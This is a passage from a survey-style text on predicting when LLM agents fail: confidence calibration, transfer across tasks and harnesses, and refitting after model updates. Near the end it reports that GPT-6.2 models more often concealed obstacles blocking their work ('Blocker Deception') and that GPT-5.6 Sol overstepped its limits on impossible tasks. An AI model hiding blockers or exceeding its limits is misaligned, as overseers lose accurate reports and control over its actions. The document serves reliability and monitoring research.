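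### Agents' confidence in their own work

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) treat predictability as one of four parts of reliability, along with consistency, robustness and safety. After each task, they show the agent its own log and ask how confident it is, from 0 to 100, that it succeeded. They use this method because most users of commercial LLMs can't see activations or token probabilities. They compute calibration, AUROC and a Brier score, subtracting the Brier score from 1 so that higher is better.

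One study tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on the 165 questions of GAIA, which require web browsing and several steps of reasoning, and on 26 airline tasks from tau-bench, a customer-service simulation. Calibration has improved clearly in recent models, especially Claude. The ability to distinguish successes from failures has generally improved on tau-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models are worse than older ones. A model that is well calibrated but poor at making this distinction can be right about its average success rate and still give no useful warning about a particular answer.

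Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* publishes the scores. Averaged over the two benchmarks, AUROC ranges from 0.54 to 0.75. The most accurate agent, which got 80% of tasks right, ties with one other for the lowest AUROC. The final results include GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7, but not Claude Opus 4.8. They were produced after repairs to the GAIA harness, which had given agents three ways to access the correct answers.

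The Brier scores are less impressive than they look, because 12 of the 15 agents would have scored higher by always reporting their own average success rate, which a developer can estimate from trial runs. For example, an agent that succeeds 80% of the time and always reports 80% confidence has an average squared error of 0.8·0.2² + 0.2·0.8² = 0.16, which gives a score of 1 − 0.16 = 0.84. The tested agent with 80% accuracy scored 0.81.

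The agent is asked about its confidence after the run, so these figures don't measure whether it can give early warning of a failure. They also pool different tasks, which means an agent could raise its AUROC just by recognising hard ones. Since Rabanser and colleagues ran every task five times, the same data could be used to calculate an AUROC that compares only runs of the same task.

### A checklist for claims of predictability

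1. **What is the forecast about?** A score for difficult tasks doesn't support a claim about failing runs, and finding the faulty step in a failed run doesn't show that anyone could have predicted the failure.
2. **Are the test tasks new?** If they also appear in the training data, the model may have memorised their failure rates.
3. **How well does a predictor do without seeing the run?** Its score belongs next to the model's.
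4. **What is the within-task AUROC?** It should come with a margin of error and the number of tasks that had both outcomes.
5. **Could a live monitor have known every input?** Final length, and any checkpoint defined as a percentage of the run, should disqualify the result.
6. **When did the developer set the threshold?** It should be fixed before the test, and the false-alarm rate measured on new successful runs.
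7. **How much of the run is left after the alarm?** The average should count missed failures as zero.
8. **Do the probabilities beat a constant?** The average failure rate is the constant to use, and the Brier score makes the comparison.
9. **Does the model beat run length?** A complicated model that only matches it has probably learned the same thing.
10. **Does acting on the alarm help?** The fair comparison spends the same number of tokens on easier tasks or on restarts without a monitor, and counts the successes lost to false alarms.

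## Using a fitted model on new tasks and in new harnesses

A behavioural model may predict failures well on familiar tasks but stop working when the tasks or the harness change. To test for this, the modeller keeps the LLM fixed and tries the behavioural model on runs increasingly unlike those used to fit it.

### Holding out tasks, task families and harnesses

| Held out | What is new in the test | What a good score could still depend on |
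|---|---|---|
| Runs chosen at random | Only the run | Memorised failure rates of the tasks |
| Whole tasks | The task | Habits of one benchmark, such as its typical run length |
| Whole task families | The kind of work | Quirks of the harness |
| Whole harnesses | The prompts, tools and control code | The tasks, unless the modeller holds those out too |

A random split of runs can't test transfer to new tasks, because almost every test run comes from a task that also appears in the training data. Suppose each task has ten runs and the modeller holds out a fifth of all runs. For a given test run, the chance that the other nine runs of its task also land in the test set is about 0.2⁹, or one in two million.

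*GRADE* (Zhao, 2026) shows how much the split between training and test runs can affect results. Its data include 600 runs of SWE-agent on only 35 tasks. Features that describe how steps depend on one another raised the AUROC by 0.085 with a random split, but lowered it by 0.011 when all runs of a task stayed on the same side of the split. On tau-bench, keeping each task's runs together reduced the gain from 0.046 to 0.028. The SWE-agent figures are noisy, since only 5 of the 35 tasks have a successful run, but they give no reason to expect a gain on new tasks.

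A full test runs every task in every harness. With one LLM, three harnesses, four families of 20 tasks each and five repeats, that takes 1,200 runs. To test predictions on new tasks, the modeller fits to three families and tests on the fourth, rotating until each family has been left out once. To test predictions in a new harness, the modeller fits to two harnesses and tests on the third, using tasks that were also left out of the fit. Rotating the harnesses gives only three such tests, which is too few to show much about how well the model would predict runs in a fourth harness.

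### New tasks from a familiar benchmark

Gill, Gogia and Guzmán (2026), in *Divergent Paths*, tested transfer to new tasks within three benchmarks, which cover customer service, function calling and medical diagnosis. They embed every action and observation, and a small neural network condenses each run into 128 numbers. Training on many tasks teaches the network to separate the successful and failed runs of each task. For a new task, the system averages the vectors of a few successful runs and of a few failed ones. It then scores another run by its distances d(S) and d(F) from the two averages:

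P(failure) = e^(−d(F)) / (e^(−d(F)) + e^(−d(S)))

A run at distance 1 from the failures and 2 from the successes has a 73% risk.

With four successes and four failures from each new task, the within-task AUROC was between 0.83 and 0.89 for three LLMs, each with a network trained only on that LLM's runs. These AUROCs are for finished runs, whose last steps may reveal the outcome. Collecting four failures can also take many runs, since an agent that fails 10% of the time needs about 40 runs of a new task, on average, to produce them.

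Weaknesses also seem to recur from task to task. In *Harness-R1* (2026), an LLM trained to repair harnesses read ten of Qwen3.5-9B's failures on each of three benchmarks and wrote one patch per benchmark. The patches raised success by 8.9 points on 1,270 other tasks from the same benchmarks. Two frontier LLMs that read the same failures wrote patches that slightly lowered success on average. Ten failures can therefore be enough to find a recurring weakness, but this depends on which LLM writes the patch.

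### Dependency graphs and run size

GRADE looks for signs of failure that might hold across different kinds of work. It represents a run as a graph with two layers. The execution layer shows the order of the steps, and the dependency layer shows which earlier steps each one relied on. For example, a booking agent might read a price, hold a reservation and then confirm it. If the price changes before the confirmation, the run fails even though every step happened in the right order.

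Logs don't state what a step relied on, so Zhao grades each dependency by its evidence. It is "observed" if the log shows the access, "declared" if extra logging records it, and "inferred" if it rests on an assumption. All the dependencies in the main tests are observed. Four numbers summarise them, each divided by the number of steps:

- **Density:** the number of dependencies.
- **Depth:** the length of the longest chain of dependencies.
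- **Blast:** the largest number of later steps that rely directly on one step.
- **Audit:** the largest number of earlier steps on which one step relies.

In the nine-step parse_date log, the agent opened legacy/dates.py at step 2 and edited it at steps 3, 5 and 7. Zhao's rule for files links each access to the previous access to the same file, which gives three dependencies in one chain. Density and depth are therefore 3/9, and blast and audit are 1/9. The rule does not capture that the later edits were responses to test errors. Two linked steps touched the same file, but one may not have relied on the other.

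Zhao compared these features with run size, meaning the counts of steps, tool calls, decisions and agents. Zhao trained a logistic regression on five collections of logs and used it to predict failure in the sixth. A harder version also excluded from training every other collection in the same family as the sixth (coding, database tools or web browsing). The table gives AUROCs.

| Held-out collection | Runs (tasks) | Run size | Size and dependencies | Run size, family withheld | Size and dependencies, family withheld |
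|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-agent | 600 (35) | 0.624 | 0.691 | 0.624 | 0.633 |
| SWE-Gym | 376 (376) | 0.359 | 0.590 | 0.339 | 0.343 |
| OpenHands | 600 (574) | 0.699 | 0.696 | 0.699 | 0.698 |
| tau-bench | 660 (165) | 0.436 | 0.553 | 0.423 | 0.518 |
| tau2-bench | 278 (278) | 0.723 | 0.663 | 0.291 | 0.548 |
| Web browsing | 600 (203) | 0.766 | 0.643 | – | – |

Run size does not reliably predict failure in a new setting. The AUROC on SWE-Gym was 0.359, which means that the relationship between size and failure there is the reverse of what the model learned elsewhere. Adding the dependency features kept every AUROC above 0.5 when only one collection was withheld, but it lowered the AUROC on three of the six collections. When the whole family was withheld, the average AUROC over the first five collections fell from 0.64 to 0.55. Some of this drop may come from less training data, since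 the training set for the SWE-Gym test shrank from 2,738 runs to 1,538.

The 0.691 on SWE-agent is also weaker evidence than it looks. Zhao built control graphs in which each step relies on the same number of earlier steps as in the real graph, but those steps are chosen at random. The control graphs scored 0.689, so knowing which steps the agent relied on added almost nothing on SWE-agent. The choice of statistical model also matters, because the combined features fell below chance on three of the six collections with a more flexible regression.

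In these tests, the LLM also changes between collections. The SWE-agent runs come from fine-tuned Llama models, the SWE-Gym runs from GPT-4o and the OpenHands runs from Qwen3-Coder. When a predictor fails on a new collection, we can't tell whether the tasks, the harness or the LLM caused the failure.

### The same LLM in another harness

No published test seems to train a failure predictor on one LLM's runs in several harnesses and then predict that LLM's failures in a new harness. *When Agents Fail* covers four harnesses and up to four LLMs on six benchmarks, which is the kind of grid such a test needs. In one case that shows how inaccurate a forecast could be, the LLM Kimi K2.7 attempted 100 multi-day office tasks from the ClawMark benchmark four times in each harness.

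| Harness | Average score, out of 100 | Runs that ended normally with a gradable result | Runs with an announced action that never came |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCode | 70.4 | 88% | 0% |
| DeepAgents | 58.7 | 53% | 0% |
| Codex CLI | 12.0 | 100% | 7% |
| Pi CLI | 11.9 | 99% | 41% |

Averaging the other three harnesses would give a forecast of 27.5 for OpenCode, 43 points too low. The last column counts runs in which the LLM stated its next step in its reasoning but returned no action or visible text. This error is common in one harness and absent from two others. It doesn't explain the low scores, because affected runs in Codex CLI and Pi CLI scored less than 1.3 points below unaffected runs in the same harness.

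Some properties vary much less between harnesses. DeepSeek V4 Flash ended 91% to 94% of its runs normally in all four harnesses, averaged over four benchmarks. Its success rate still depended on the harness, ranging from 21% to 51% on LOCA-Bench, which tests planning with long contexts.

A correction learned for one pair of LLM and harness may not hold on other tasks. On a set of 45 software bugs, Kimi in Codex CLI finished normally 17.6 percentage points less often than one would predict from the separate averages for Kimi and Codex CLI. On LOCA-Bench, it finished normally 14.4 percentage points more often than predicted.

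### Traits that follow the LLM

The broadest search for habits that stay with an LLM is *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents*. Its method, A-B-D (Agent Behavioral-Data), starts from 345,667 run logs and works as follows:

1. Discard unusable logs, such as those with an unknown harness, several agents or fewer than five steps. This leaves 213,796.
2. Group the logs by LLM, task type and harness. Drop groups with fewer than 10 logs and LLMs that appear in only one task type, then sample at most 30 logs per group, balancing successes and failures where possible. The final sample has 27,803 logs from 80 LLMs, 50 harnesses and 12 task types.
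3. Have an LLM label the behaviours in each step, such as planning, reasoning or executing. The labels give 211 features, such as how often planning follows evaluation. A word-counting program adds 107 features of the agent's language.
4. Remove the estimated effects of task type and harness from each feature.
5. Keep the features that pass three tests of whether they belong to the LLM.
6. Use factor analysis, which finds features that rise and fall together, to combine them into a few traits.

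The adjustment in the fourth step uses the equation

y = μ + α(task) + β(harness) + γ(LLM) + e

where y is a feature's value in one run, μ is a constant and e is the unexplained remainder. If a harness adds 10 points to the share of planning, a run with 45% planning in that harness counts as 35%.

The first test in step 5 splits each LLM's runs on a task type in half and requires the two sets of averages to agree (a corrected correlation of at least 0.7). The second requires differences between LLMs on one task type to reappear on others, with an average correlation of at least 0.3. The third requires at least 10% of the variation between runs to lie between LLMs. Of the 318 features, 179 passed the first test, 118 of those passed the second and 79 passed all three. They form six traits:

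| Trait | What a high-scoring agent does | An LLM with a high score | Correlation with success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planful | States its next move at almost every step | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.38 |
| Deliberate | Analyses each result before acting | Kimi K2.7 Code | 0.06 |
| Talkative | Writes full sentences rather than terse notes | GPT-4o | 0.00 |
| Responsible | Writes "we", "you", "please" and "thanks" | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | −0.31 |
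| Energetic | Narrates its checks with phrases like "Great, I can see" | DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | −0.20 |
| Absolutist | Uses many words like "never" and "all" | Gemini 3 Pro | −0.11 |

The researchers repeated the whole analysis 12 times, leaving out a different task type each time. Planful and deliberate reappeared every time with nearly the same features, while absolutist was the least stable trait. This shows that the same traits emerge from different tasks, but not that an LLM would score the same on the omitted task type. The second test is more relevant to that, but its pass mark is a correlation of only 0.3, which means that an LLM's average on one task type accounts for 9% of the variation between LLMs on another. The correlation for the share of planning is 0.52, which accounts for 27% of the variation.

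The evidence for transfer between harnesses is weaker. The researchers never held out a harness for testing, and their equation assumes that a harness shifts every LLM by the same amount. The grid in *When Agents Fail* contradicts this assumption, at least for normal completion. The labels are also doubtful. In a check of 56 steps, a person found planning in 11 and the labelling LLM found it in 22, and their overall agreement was poor (kappa 0.30). Some of the text labelled as planning may only reflect a style of writing.

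So far the traits describe style and don't predict failures. The correlations with success compare LLMs with each other, so they can't show which of an LLM's runs will fail. Newer LLMs are also more planful (correlation 0.42), and they may succeed more often for other reasons. The study's conclusion that planfulness "directly aids task success" therefore goes beyond its evidence. Even for the share of planning, most of the variation is between runs of the same LLM, and only 24% is between LLMs.

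Asking an LLM about its personality cannot replace reading its logs. The six traits had an average absolute correlation of only 0.11 with the LLMs' own answers to a standard personality questionnaire. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) makes a similar point about safety tests. It calls the assumption that an LLM's answers predict an agent's behaviour strong and unsubstantiated, partly because an LLM inside a harness receives far larger and more complex inputs.

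### Two agents that differ only in a new setting

Collecting more logs of the same kind can't always make a fitted model transfer. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) ask what an observer can deduce about an agent's choices in a changed environment. Their assumptions favour the observer. They assume that the agent acts as if it had a causal model of the world and chose whatever is best according to that model. The model is "grounded", meaning that it gives the right probabilities for the results of every decision in the familiar environment. They also assume that the observer knows those probabilities and can see the payoff the agent is trying to maximise.

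In their example, a medical AI chooses between treatments 0 and 1. There are five equally common types of patient, which nobody can tell apart, and a blood-pressure reading Z of 0 or 1. A second drug then sets Z to 1 for everyone. The table shows which treatments work for each type, first in the familiar setting and then according to two possible agents.

| Patient type | Usual Z | Works in the familiar setting | Agent A's belief with Z set to 1 | Agent B's belief with Z set to 1 |
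|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 only | 1 only | 1 only |
| 2 | 0 | 1 only | neither | 0 only |
| 3 | 0 | 0 only | 1 only | 0 only |
| 4 | 1 | both | both | both |
| 5 | 0 | neither | 1 only | 0 only |

In the familiar setting, treatment 1 works for 60% of patients and treatment 0 for 40%, so both agents choose treatment 1. With Z set to 1, agent A expects treatment 1 to work for 80% and treatment 0 for 20%, so it still chooses treatment 1. Agent B expects treatment 1 to work for 40% and treatment 0 for 80%, so it switches to treatment 0. The agents disagree only about types 2, 3 and 5, which never had Z = 1 in the familiar setting, so no amount of data from that setting can tell the two agents apart.

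Sometimes the observer can still rule out a decision. Let p be the share of familiar cases with Z = 1, and let s(d) be the share of all cases that have Z = 1 and go well under decision d. At worst, the agent believes that d would fail in every case not yet seen with Z = 1. At best, it believes that another decision d* would succeed in all of them. If the agent has no other information when it chooses, the observer can be sure that it will reject d* only if, for some d,

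s(d) − s(d*) − (1 − p) > 0

For the medical AI, the test for ruling out treatment 0 gives 0.4 − 0.2 − 0.6 = −0.4, and the test for treatment 1 gives −0.8, so the observer can't rule out either. If Z were 1 in 90% of cases, and s were 0.8 for treatment 1 and 0.3 for treatment 0, the test for treatment 0 would give 0.4, and the observer could rule it out.

Since s(d) can't exceed p, the condition can hold only if p is above one half. If a tool times out in 2% of an agent's runs, we can't tell from those runs what the agent would do if the tool always timed out. Bellot and colleagues also prove that the bounds get tighter if the observer has seen the agent in several environments where experimenters fixed some of the variables, which is another reason to plant faults. If the agent learns that something has changed but not how, we can't use its past behaviour to rule out anything it might do.

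Weaker assumptions make the bounds looser. If the agent's probabilities can be off by up to 0.1, the −0.4 becomes −0.55. If the agent pursues a goal with no known connection to the payoff the observer sees, the observer learns nothing about its choices in the new environment.

The negative part of the theorem applies to LLM agents more readily than the positive part. If logs can't determine what a perfectly consistent agent would do, allowing inconsistent agents only adds possibilities. But using the positive part to rule out a decision requires showing that the LLM agent has a grounded model and reliably chooses what that model rates best. Agents that act differently in identical runs don't obviously meet this condition.

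The theorem is about certainty over every agent that fits the data, so LLM agents may still be predictable in practice. A useful failure forecast only has to be right more often than a simple baseline. Agents A and B are mathematical constructions, and the proof doesn't show that real LLMs differ in this way. A modeller may also know things that the theorem leaves out, such as the harness's code, and can usually run the agent in the new environment.

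### Which parts of a profile carry over

Action habits are the part of a fitted model most likely to carry over, but only as tendencies. How often an agent plans or analyses depends partly on the LLM. The possible order of its steps depends more on the tools and harness, which is why one state machine could replay runs from four LLMs in the same harness. A habit may also persist while its link to failure changes. Deng's comparison of two agent systems found that long series of edits were linked to failure in only one of them.

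Tool-specific errors can recur on new tasks with the same tools, as the *Harness-R1* patches suggest, but a modeller shouldn't expect them in a new harness. For example, Kimi's missing actions would feature prominently in a profile based on Pi CLI but would not appear in one based on OpenCode. Broader categories of failure seem to transfer better. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) examined research agents built on Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI with LLMs from several families, and found that the same failure mechanisms recur across combinations of harness and LLM. This supports reusing a list of failure types, but not the frequency of each type.

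Responses to failure are the hardest part to judge, because the log may show the harness's response rather than the LLM's. In the ClawMark runs, Codex CLI retried after badly formatted actions, while Pi CLI restarted only after one kind of error. OpenCode had no external fallback, and DeepAgents ran an extra pass to finish the work. A profile entry such as "retries after an error" could therefore describe code in the original harness that a new harness lacks.

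When the harness changes, a modeller can keep the list of failure types but should re-estimate their frequencies and the alarm thresholds. Recovery is a good place to start, because the modeller can read the new harness's code to find which retries are automatic and plant faults to see what the LLM does in the remaining cases.

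## Checking and refitting the model when the LLM is updated

After an LLM update, the modeller has to test which parts of the fitted model still hold. A developer can see what has changed in a new harness by reading its code, but nobody can work out an LLM's new behaviour by reading its weights, which many vendors keep secret anyway.

### How control engineers track a changing system

Control engineers monitor a model's residuals, decide when the system has changed, and re-estimate the model with less weight on old data.

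One large residual is usually noise, so they look for evidence that builds up. A standard method is the cumulative sum (CUSUM) test. Suppose a model predicts that an agent will fail in 10% of runs, and the developer wants to know quickly if the rate rises to 30%. After run n, the test updates a score g:

g(n) = max(0, g(n−1) + s(n))

Here s(n) is the natural logarithm of how many times more likely the outcome is at the higher failure rate than at the lower one. A failure adds ln(0.3/0.1) = 1.10 and a success adds ln(0.7/0.9) = −0.25, so a little over four successes cancel one failure. The alarm goes off when g passes a level h. With h = 5, false alarms are on average at least e⁵, or 148, runs apart, and a real rise to 30% triggers the alarm after about 30 runs. Lowering h detects a rise sooner but causes more false alarms.

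To re-estimate the model, engineers multiply each squared residual by a weight that shrinks with age:

V(θ) = Σ λ^(N−t) · (y(t) − ŷ(t|θ))²

N is the time of the latest reading, and λ is the forgetting factor, a number between 0 and 1. With λ = 1 this is ordinary least squares.

Suppose the system with the worn valve is y(t) = 0.5·y(t−1) + b·u(t−1), where the engineer knows the coefficient 0.5 and the input u stays at 1. Each reading then gives its own estimate of b, which is y(t) − 0.5·y(t−1). The valve wears after the third reading, and b falls from 2 to 1.

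| Reading | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Combined estimate of b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate from this reading | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | |
| Weight with λ = 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.60 |
| Weight with λ = 0.5 | 0.06 | 0.13 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.23 |

Forgetting brings the estimate closer to the true value of 1 but also makes it noisier. In the long run, an estimate with forgetting factor λ is as noisy as a plain average of (1 + λ)/(1 − λ) readings, which is only 3 readings for λ = 0.5 and 99 for λ = 0.98. The estimate with λ = 0.98 is steadier but adjusts more slowly, taking 114 readings to complete 90% of the adjustment to a sudden change.

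### Gradual drift and sudden replacement

A forgetting factor suits gradual change, such as new kinds of tasks, changes to website layouts and growth in the agent's stored memory, because recent runs are then a better guide than old ones. When a vendor replaces the LLM, every earlier run comes from a different system, and a run from the day before the switch is no more relevant than one from the month before. A forgetting factor of 0.98 would keep mixing data from the two LLMs for more than a hundred runs after the switch.

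If the developer knows the date of the switch, it makes more sense to discount all the old runs once, by the same amount. In the invented profile entry, the agent ran fewer tests to get a pass in 24 of the 80 runs that met the condition. Suppose the new LLM does this in 2 of the first 20 such runs.

| Treatment of the 80 old runs | Estimated frequency |
|---|---|
| Count them in full | 26% |
| Count them as 9 runs | 16% |
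| Ignore them | 10% |

How much to discount old frequencies depends on how far they usually move at an update. If the typical change is s, an old frequency p carries about as much information as p(1 − p)/s² new runs, which is about 9 runs when p is 30% and s is 15 percentage points. But a developer can only guess s until they have been through several updates.

The date of an update is not always known, because a provider can change what runs under the same model name. Even an announced version may not be final. *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Keverenge, 2026) reports that early testers complained that the models got stuck in unproductive loops and declared tasks finished too soon. OpenAI replied that some reviewers had missed last-minute improvements. A profile fitted to those early runs might list weaknesses that the released models don't have, so each log should record the exact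 version.

### How much behaviour depends on the LLM

In *Agent trajectories as programs*, Oderinwale (2026) tested whether agents can be recognised from their habits alone by converting public logs of coding agents into sequences of actions and training a classifier to name the agent behind an unseen log. The classifier was right 85.7% of the time, against 11.1% for guessing. Keeping all runs of a task on the same side of the train-test split changed the accuracy by less than one point, so the classifier had not simply memorised tasks.

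Some of that accuracy comes from recognising harnesses. Agentless and Moatless, two harnesses that largely fix the order of steps, could be identified almost perfectly. GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, which both ran in SWE-agent, were the easiest to confuse.

Oderinwale compared agents' mixes of actions using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which ranges from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). The divergence was 0.518 between generations of one LLM family and 0.533 between two harnesses running the same LLM, though only Claude 3.5 appears in two harnesses. On this evidence, a new generation of LLM needs about as much checking as a new harness. The divergence was much lower, 0.25, between Claude 3.7 and a smaller LLM trained on its runs, so an update that the vendor trained on its predecessor's output may preserve more of the predecessor's behaviour.

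Oderinwale's figures for three generations of Claude in SWE-agent show how quickly a profile can go out of date:

| | Claude 3.5 | Claude 3.7 | Claude 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks solved | 24% | 51% | 59% |
| Average steps per run | 33 | 34 | 65 |
| Runs that edit before searching or reading | 54% | 0% | 0% |
| Runs with five edits in a row | 16% | 2% | 3% |
| Runs with a test within five steps of an edit | 90% | 18% | 0% |

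A profile of Claude 3.5 would have ranked editing without reading near the top, and the next version never did it. The last row is harder to believe, because an agent that never tests is unlikely to solve 59% of tasks. The newer Claude models did much of their work through shell commands, so the labelling rules probably missed many of their tests. If so, the update made the encoding of the logs inaccurate, which a modeller could easily mistake for a change in the agent. The logs are also public submissions, and the submitters may have changed SWE-agent or its prompts between submissions.

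An agent's behaviour can change even when its success rate stays the same. *Dissecting Model Behavior Through Agent Trajectories* (Gupta, Chaturvedi and colleagues, 2026) compares 38 LLMs over 153,990 runs in one harness, with small adaptations for each model family. At each step it measures D, the share of a known correct fix that the agent's code still lacks, and defines backtracking as D minus its lowest value so far in the run. If an agent has written three of the four parts of a fix and then deletes one, D rises from 0.25 to 0.5 and backtracking is 0.25. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro solved the same share of SWE-bench Verified, but Gemini's average backtracking peaked at 0.047, compared with 0.014 for Claude.

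*Interpreting Coding Agents Through Their Behavioral Trajectories* (2026), a study of 143,209 coding runs, finds that the LLM, the harness and the level of reasoning effort all shift behaviour systematically, while behavioural profiles remain distinctive across repositories and programming languages. Raising the effort setting therefore in effect changes the system, even if the LLM's name stays the same.

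### Probes that detect a replaced LLM

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Is Behind the Harness?*, built a detector called LIDAR for developers who suspect that a provider is serving a different LLM from the advertised one. Where Oderinwale used existing logs, they chose the inputs, which is excitation by design. The agent attempts three small coding tasks, each in two versions:

| Task | Version A | Version B |
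|---|---|---|
| Fix a function that mishandles blank text | The prompt doesn't mention tests | The prompt asks for a test run before finishing |
| Run the tests, then fix a function | The tests run normally | The first test run returns a temporary error |
| Rewrite a function to a specification | The tests agree with the specification | One old test contradicts it |

The six runs together form one sample, which LIDAR describes by 272 features, such as whether the agent checked its work after its last edit. It then compares the sample x with reference samples from each LLM, using the squared distance

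d² = (x − m)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − m)

where m is a reference point for one LLM and Σ records how much the features vary, singly and together, between repeated samples from the same LLM. With a single feature, this is the squared residual divided by the variance. If an LLM uses 4 commands on average, a sample with 7 gives d² = 9 when the standard deviation is 1, but only 1 when it is 3.

Wang and colleagues collected 15 reference samples for each of 24 LLMs in each of three harnesses. The LLMs included successive versions, such as GLM-5.1, GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3. LIDAR correctly identified the LLM for 91.4% of new samples in OpenCode, 98.9% in OpenHands and 96.3% in mini-swe-agent, compared with about 4% for guessing. The references were specific to each harness, and Wang and colleagues did not test identification through an unknown harness.

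An updated LLM will not be among LIDAR's references, so a harder test by Wang and colleagues is closer to the problem of detecting updates. They kept references for only 16 LLMs and tested LIDAR on those and on four others from the same families. It flagged 85% to 88% of the samples from the four as unknown. But it also rejected or misidentified 24% to 29% of the samples from the 16, so one mismatch is weak evidence of a change. If the developer raises an alarm only when at least three of five samples don't match the expected LLM, the check would catch 97% of replacements with a false-alarm rate of about 10%, based on the OpenCode figures. It would require 30 short runs. This calculation treats errors as independent, which they aren't if LIDAR consistently misidentifies certain LLMs.

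A distinctive fingerprint is a good reason to build a profile for one LLM, because its habits are stable enough to recognise in new runs, but it also gives reason to doubt that the profile will fit the next LLM. A change in fingerprint doesn't prove that the failures have changed. LIDAR's evidence is spread over dozens of small habits, including how the agent words its messages, and many of them may be unrelated to failure. The four-LLM test in *Automata from Agent Traces* provides more direct evidence, because its failure predictors lost accuracy on LLMs they had not been trained on.

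### Failures that shrink and failures that grow

OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, published in November 2026, describes an update that made some failures less common and others more common. The new models scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests and took fewer improper actions in simulated workplaces. In two tests, however, they more often failed to mention obstacles that blocked their work, such as a missing file. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) covers this problem in a section called "Blocker Deception".

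A profile fitted to GPT-6 Astra would therefore predict too many improper actions and too few omissions, and the two errors could cancel out in an overall failure rate. The omissions could also weaken a failure predictor that uses the agent's messages. If the old LLM usually reported a missing file and the new one often doesn't, the predictor loses that warning sign. The tool results in the log would still show the missing file, so features based on them should stay more reliable after the update.

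A failure can disappear when the LLM is updated, at least in one test. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol, without safeguards, overstepped its limits in 48% of cases when it faced a very hard or impossible task, and that GPT-6 Astra never did. A modeller would notice a change this large within a few runs, because an agent with a 48% failure rate has less than a 4% chance of getting through five runs without a failure. But for realistic browsing and workplace tasks, OpenAI says only that misaligned and destructive actions are significantly less likely. The modeller should remove such a failure from the behavioural model only for the conditions in which the new LLM has been tested.

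### Harness fixes that suit only one LLM

Developers often respond to an LLM's weakness by changing the harness, and the change stays in place when the LLM is replaced. Gupta and colleagues warn that a fix tuned to one LLM's quirks can make the next one perform worse. In their comparisons between LLM families, telling Claude models to "make 50+ tool calls" got them to check their assumptions more often, but Gemini and Grok frequently made empty calls to reach the target when given the same prompt. Line numbers in file listings help most LLMs, but Grok 4.20 had trouble separating them from the text.

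*Bridging intent and execution in agentic systems*, an article about the same harness, reports that improvements made for one model version often fade with newer models or even lower performance, but gives no figures. A prompt can also have opposite effects on different LLMs. In *Towards Predictive Models of Strategic Behaviour in Large Language Model Agents*, Cuhel, Za and Panos found this with instructions about rationality in games of cooperation and competition.

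General improvements seem to last longer. Gupta and colleagues' harness shows the LLM what each edit changed and rejects edits that could apply in more than one place. It matched or beat the published score in 61 of 66 combinations of LLM and benchmark. The LLMs included several generations of Claude and GPT.

Cui, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *ECDYSIS*, tried to measure how many automatic harness edits merely accommodate one LLM. In one of their cases, the system removed a legitimate action from the harness because the LLM kept misusing it. A better LLM would use the action correctly, but the ban would still apply. They classified the edits by hand for three ways of revising a harness:

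| Method | Edits that accommodate the LLM | Average success, five LLMs |
|---|---|---|
| Fix each failure separately | 60.0% | 58.7% |
| Pool failures from many tasks | 75.6% | 64.6% |
| Pool failures, then have several LLM roles debate the cause | 45.5% | 69.6% |

A failure that recurs across tasks may come from a flaw in the harness or from a habit of the LLM, which is probably why pooling alone raised the share of accommodation. Accommodation can't be all that matters, since pooling alone had the most of it and still beat separate fixes. The researchers also classified the edits themselves, using their own judgement, and included edits that the system later rolled back.

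Cui and colleagues also revised a harness using Qwen3-8B's failures and tested it with Qwen3-32B. Separate fixes gave 65% success and the full method 75%. The scores suggest a test set of only 20 tasks, so the gap may be just two tasks. The two LLMs also differ in size rather than generation, so the result is weak evidence about updates. *Self-Harness*, by contrast, targets the weaknesses of a particular LLM. That is reasonable as long as someone checks the fixes again when the LLM changes.

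### How few new runs are enough

Refitting would take little work if a handful of observations could adjust an old model to a new LLM. Cuhel and colleagues studied more than 200,000 decisions by seven frontier LLMs in game-theoretic scenarios. Given an LLM's behaviour in 5 to 10 calibration scenarios, their method forecast its behaviour in others with an average R² of 0.51, and 0.70 at best. At an R² of 0.51, the typical error is still about 70% as large as the error from always predicting the average.

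Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026), in *Predicting Decisions of AI Agents from Limited Interaction through Text-Tabular Modeling*, predicted whether an unfamiliar agent would accept an offer. They trained on 13 agents, each with a different LLM but the same prompts, and tested on 91 agents that students had built for a competition. Each decision is a row in a table, with columns for the state of the game, the conversation and the internal activations of a small LLM that reads the game. The predictor combines rows from the 13 old agents with rows from the few games it has seen the new agent play. These are the AUROCs with the best of three small LLMs:

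| Games observed | 0 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bargaining over a fixed sum | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.79 | 0.83 |
| Negotiating a price | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.85 |

In bargaining, most of the useful information came from watching the new agent, while in price negotiation the old agents' behaviour was already a good guide. The table also has a column identifying the agent behind each row, and removing it lowered the bargaining AUROC at 16 games from 0.83 to 0.78. A modeller could treat LLM versions the same way, keeping the old runs and labelling each with its version so that the behavioural model can learn which patterns the versions share.

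However, the students' agents all used Gemini 2.5 Flash or Flash-Lite and differed in their harnesses, so this did not test an LLM update. Both studies also concern games, not tool use. A game yields a clear decision every time, whereas failures of a working agent can be rare. If an agent fails in 5% of runs, there is a 44% chance of seeing no failures in 16 runs.

With so few failures, it is safer to adjust a couple of numbers than to refit the whole model. A common choice is

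logit(p_new) = a + b · logit(p_old), where logit(p) = ln(p/(1 − p))

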